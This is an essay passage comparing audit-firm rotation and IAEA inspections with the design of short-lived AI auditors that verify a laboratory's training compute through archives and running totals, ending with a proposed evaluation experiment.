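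DeFond and Zhang's *A Review of Archival Auditing Research* (2014) found little support in the literature for the claim that long auditor tenure lowers audit quality. The studies mostly measure quality indirectly, for example through unusual accounting adjustments, so they could miss small effects in either direction. The evidence that audits are weaker in the first few years seems somewhat stronger than the evidence that they decline later, but it does not settle whether governments should force companies to change audit firms.

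The European Union adopted compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2014 and tried to limit the disruption. Listed companies, banks and insurers must normally change firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer periods in some cases. The partners who lead an audit must step aside within seven years. The outgoing firm must give its successor access to relevant information and the past reports it wrote for the company's audit committee. Audit firms must also rotate their senior staff gradually, so that the whole team does not leave at once.

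### Lost records and lost familiarity

The IAEA has experienced people and old files on Iran's bombed sites, but its record of them stops in June 2025. A newly appointed accounting firm in Milan has a company's complete books but no experience of the company. An AI auditor can have a gap in its records, no experience of the organization it audits, or both, depending on what its operator keeps.

| Situation | Is there a usable record up to the present? | Is the examiner familiar with the site? |
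|---|---|---|
| IAEA at the bombed sites in Iran | No | Yes, as it was before the attacks |
| New accounting firm | Yes | No |
| Ephemeral AI auditor with an archive | Yes, as far as it may read it | No |
| Ephemeral AI auditor without an archive | No | No |

In the monthly audit, the April auditor is new to the laboratory, just as the accounting firm is new to its client. The auditor can still use a committed archive to catch the training run split between March and April. Without the archive, it also lacks the March figure.

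The auditor could try to build a new baseline by having someone count the laboratory's chips and list its saved models, just as inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium. But no one can tell from a saved model's file that 60 units of computing went into it in March. Cumulative training resembles centrifuge production because a later inspection of what remains cannot recover the total. An operator who wants to keep as little information as possible should therefore keep the running totals and let each new auditor check the chips again.

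The archive also has to be kept up to date. If a laboratory refused access for six months, the earlier records would not show an auditor what had happened during that time. The parties would have to decide beforehand how long a gap they would tolerate and what the consequences would be. The codes for incomplete records and refused access would let the auditor report the gap, much as the IAEA does with Iran. If the auditor could answer only yes or no, it would have to clear or accuse the laboratory despite the missing evidence.

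### Where the comparison is weak

Much of the extra work in the first year of a company audit goes into learning how the business operates. A language model could do some of this in minutes, because it can read a year of files much faster than a new accounting team can. The extra costs that the GAO and the Italian researchers reported are therefore a poor guide to what a fresh AI auditor would cost.

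An AI auditor may read past records faster than a human, but it can't recover what nobody wrote down. A human auditor may remember that the finance director became vague whenever she asked about one warehouse, though she might not have put this in her notes because it was only a suspicion. An AI auditor's archive would probably leave out even more, because the laboratory would want it to contain as few secrets as possible. For example, a ledger with one row per training job protects the laboratory well but gives a new auditor almost no sense of what normal work there looks like.

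An accounting firm also stops being new to a client after a few years. If audit quality was lower in the early Italian years because the auditors lacked experience that files cannot replace, an ephemeral auditor would have the same weakness every month. If quality was lower mainly because the auditors wanted to be reappointed, we could infer very little from the result about an AI system that nobody pays.

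A fresh instance brings only some of the benefits of a new audit firm. It has no ties to the laboratory's staff and no earlier conclusions of its own to defend, which should help it notice old mistakes, at least if it cannot see its predecessors' conclusions in the archive. But it has the same weights as its predecessors, so it will tend to overlook the same things. Switching to another developer's model would be closer to changing audit firms.

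Researchers could measure the two losses by inventing a year of compute records with several hidden violations and giving them to the same model under four different rules: no archive, running totals only, the full records of past months, or one continuous context for the whole year. Comparing the first two would show how much the totals help. Comparing the last two would show roughly how much an auditor gains from following the laboratory all year.
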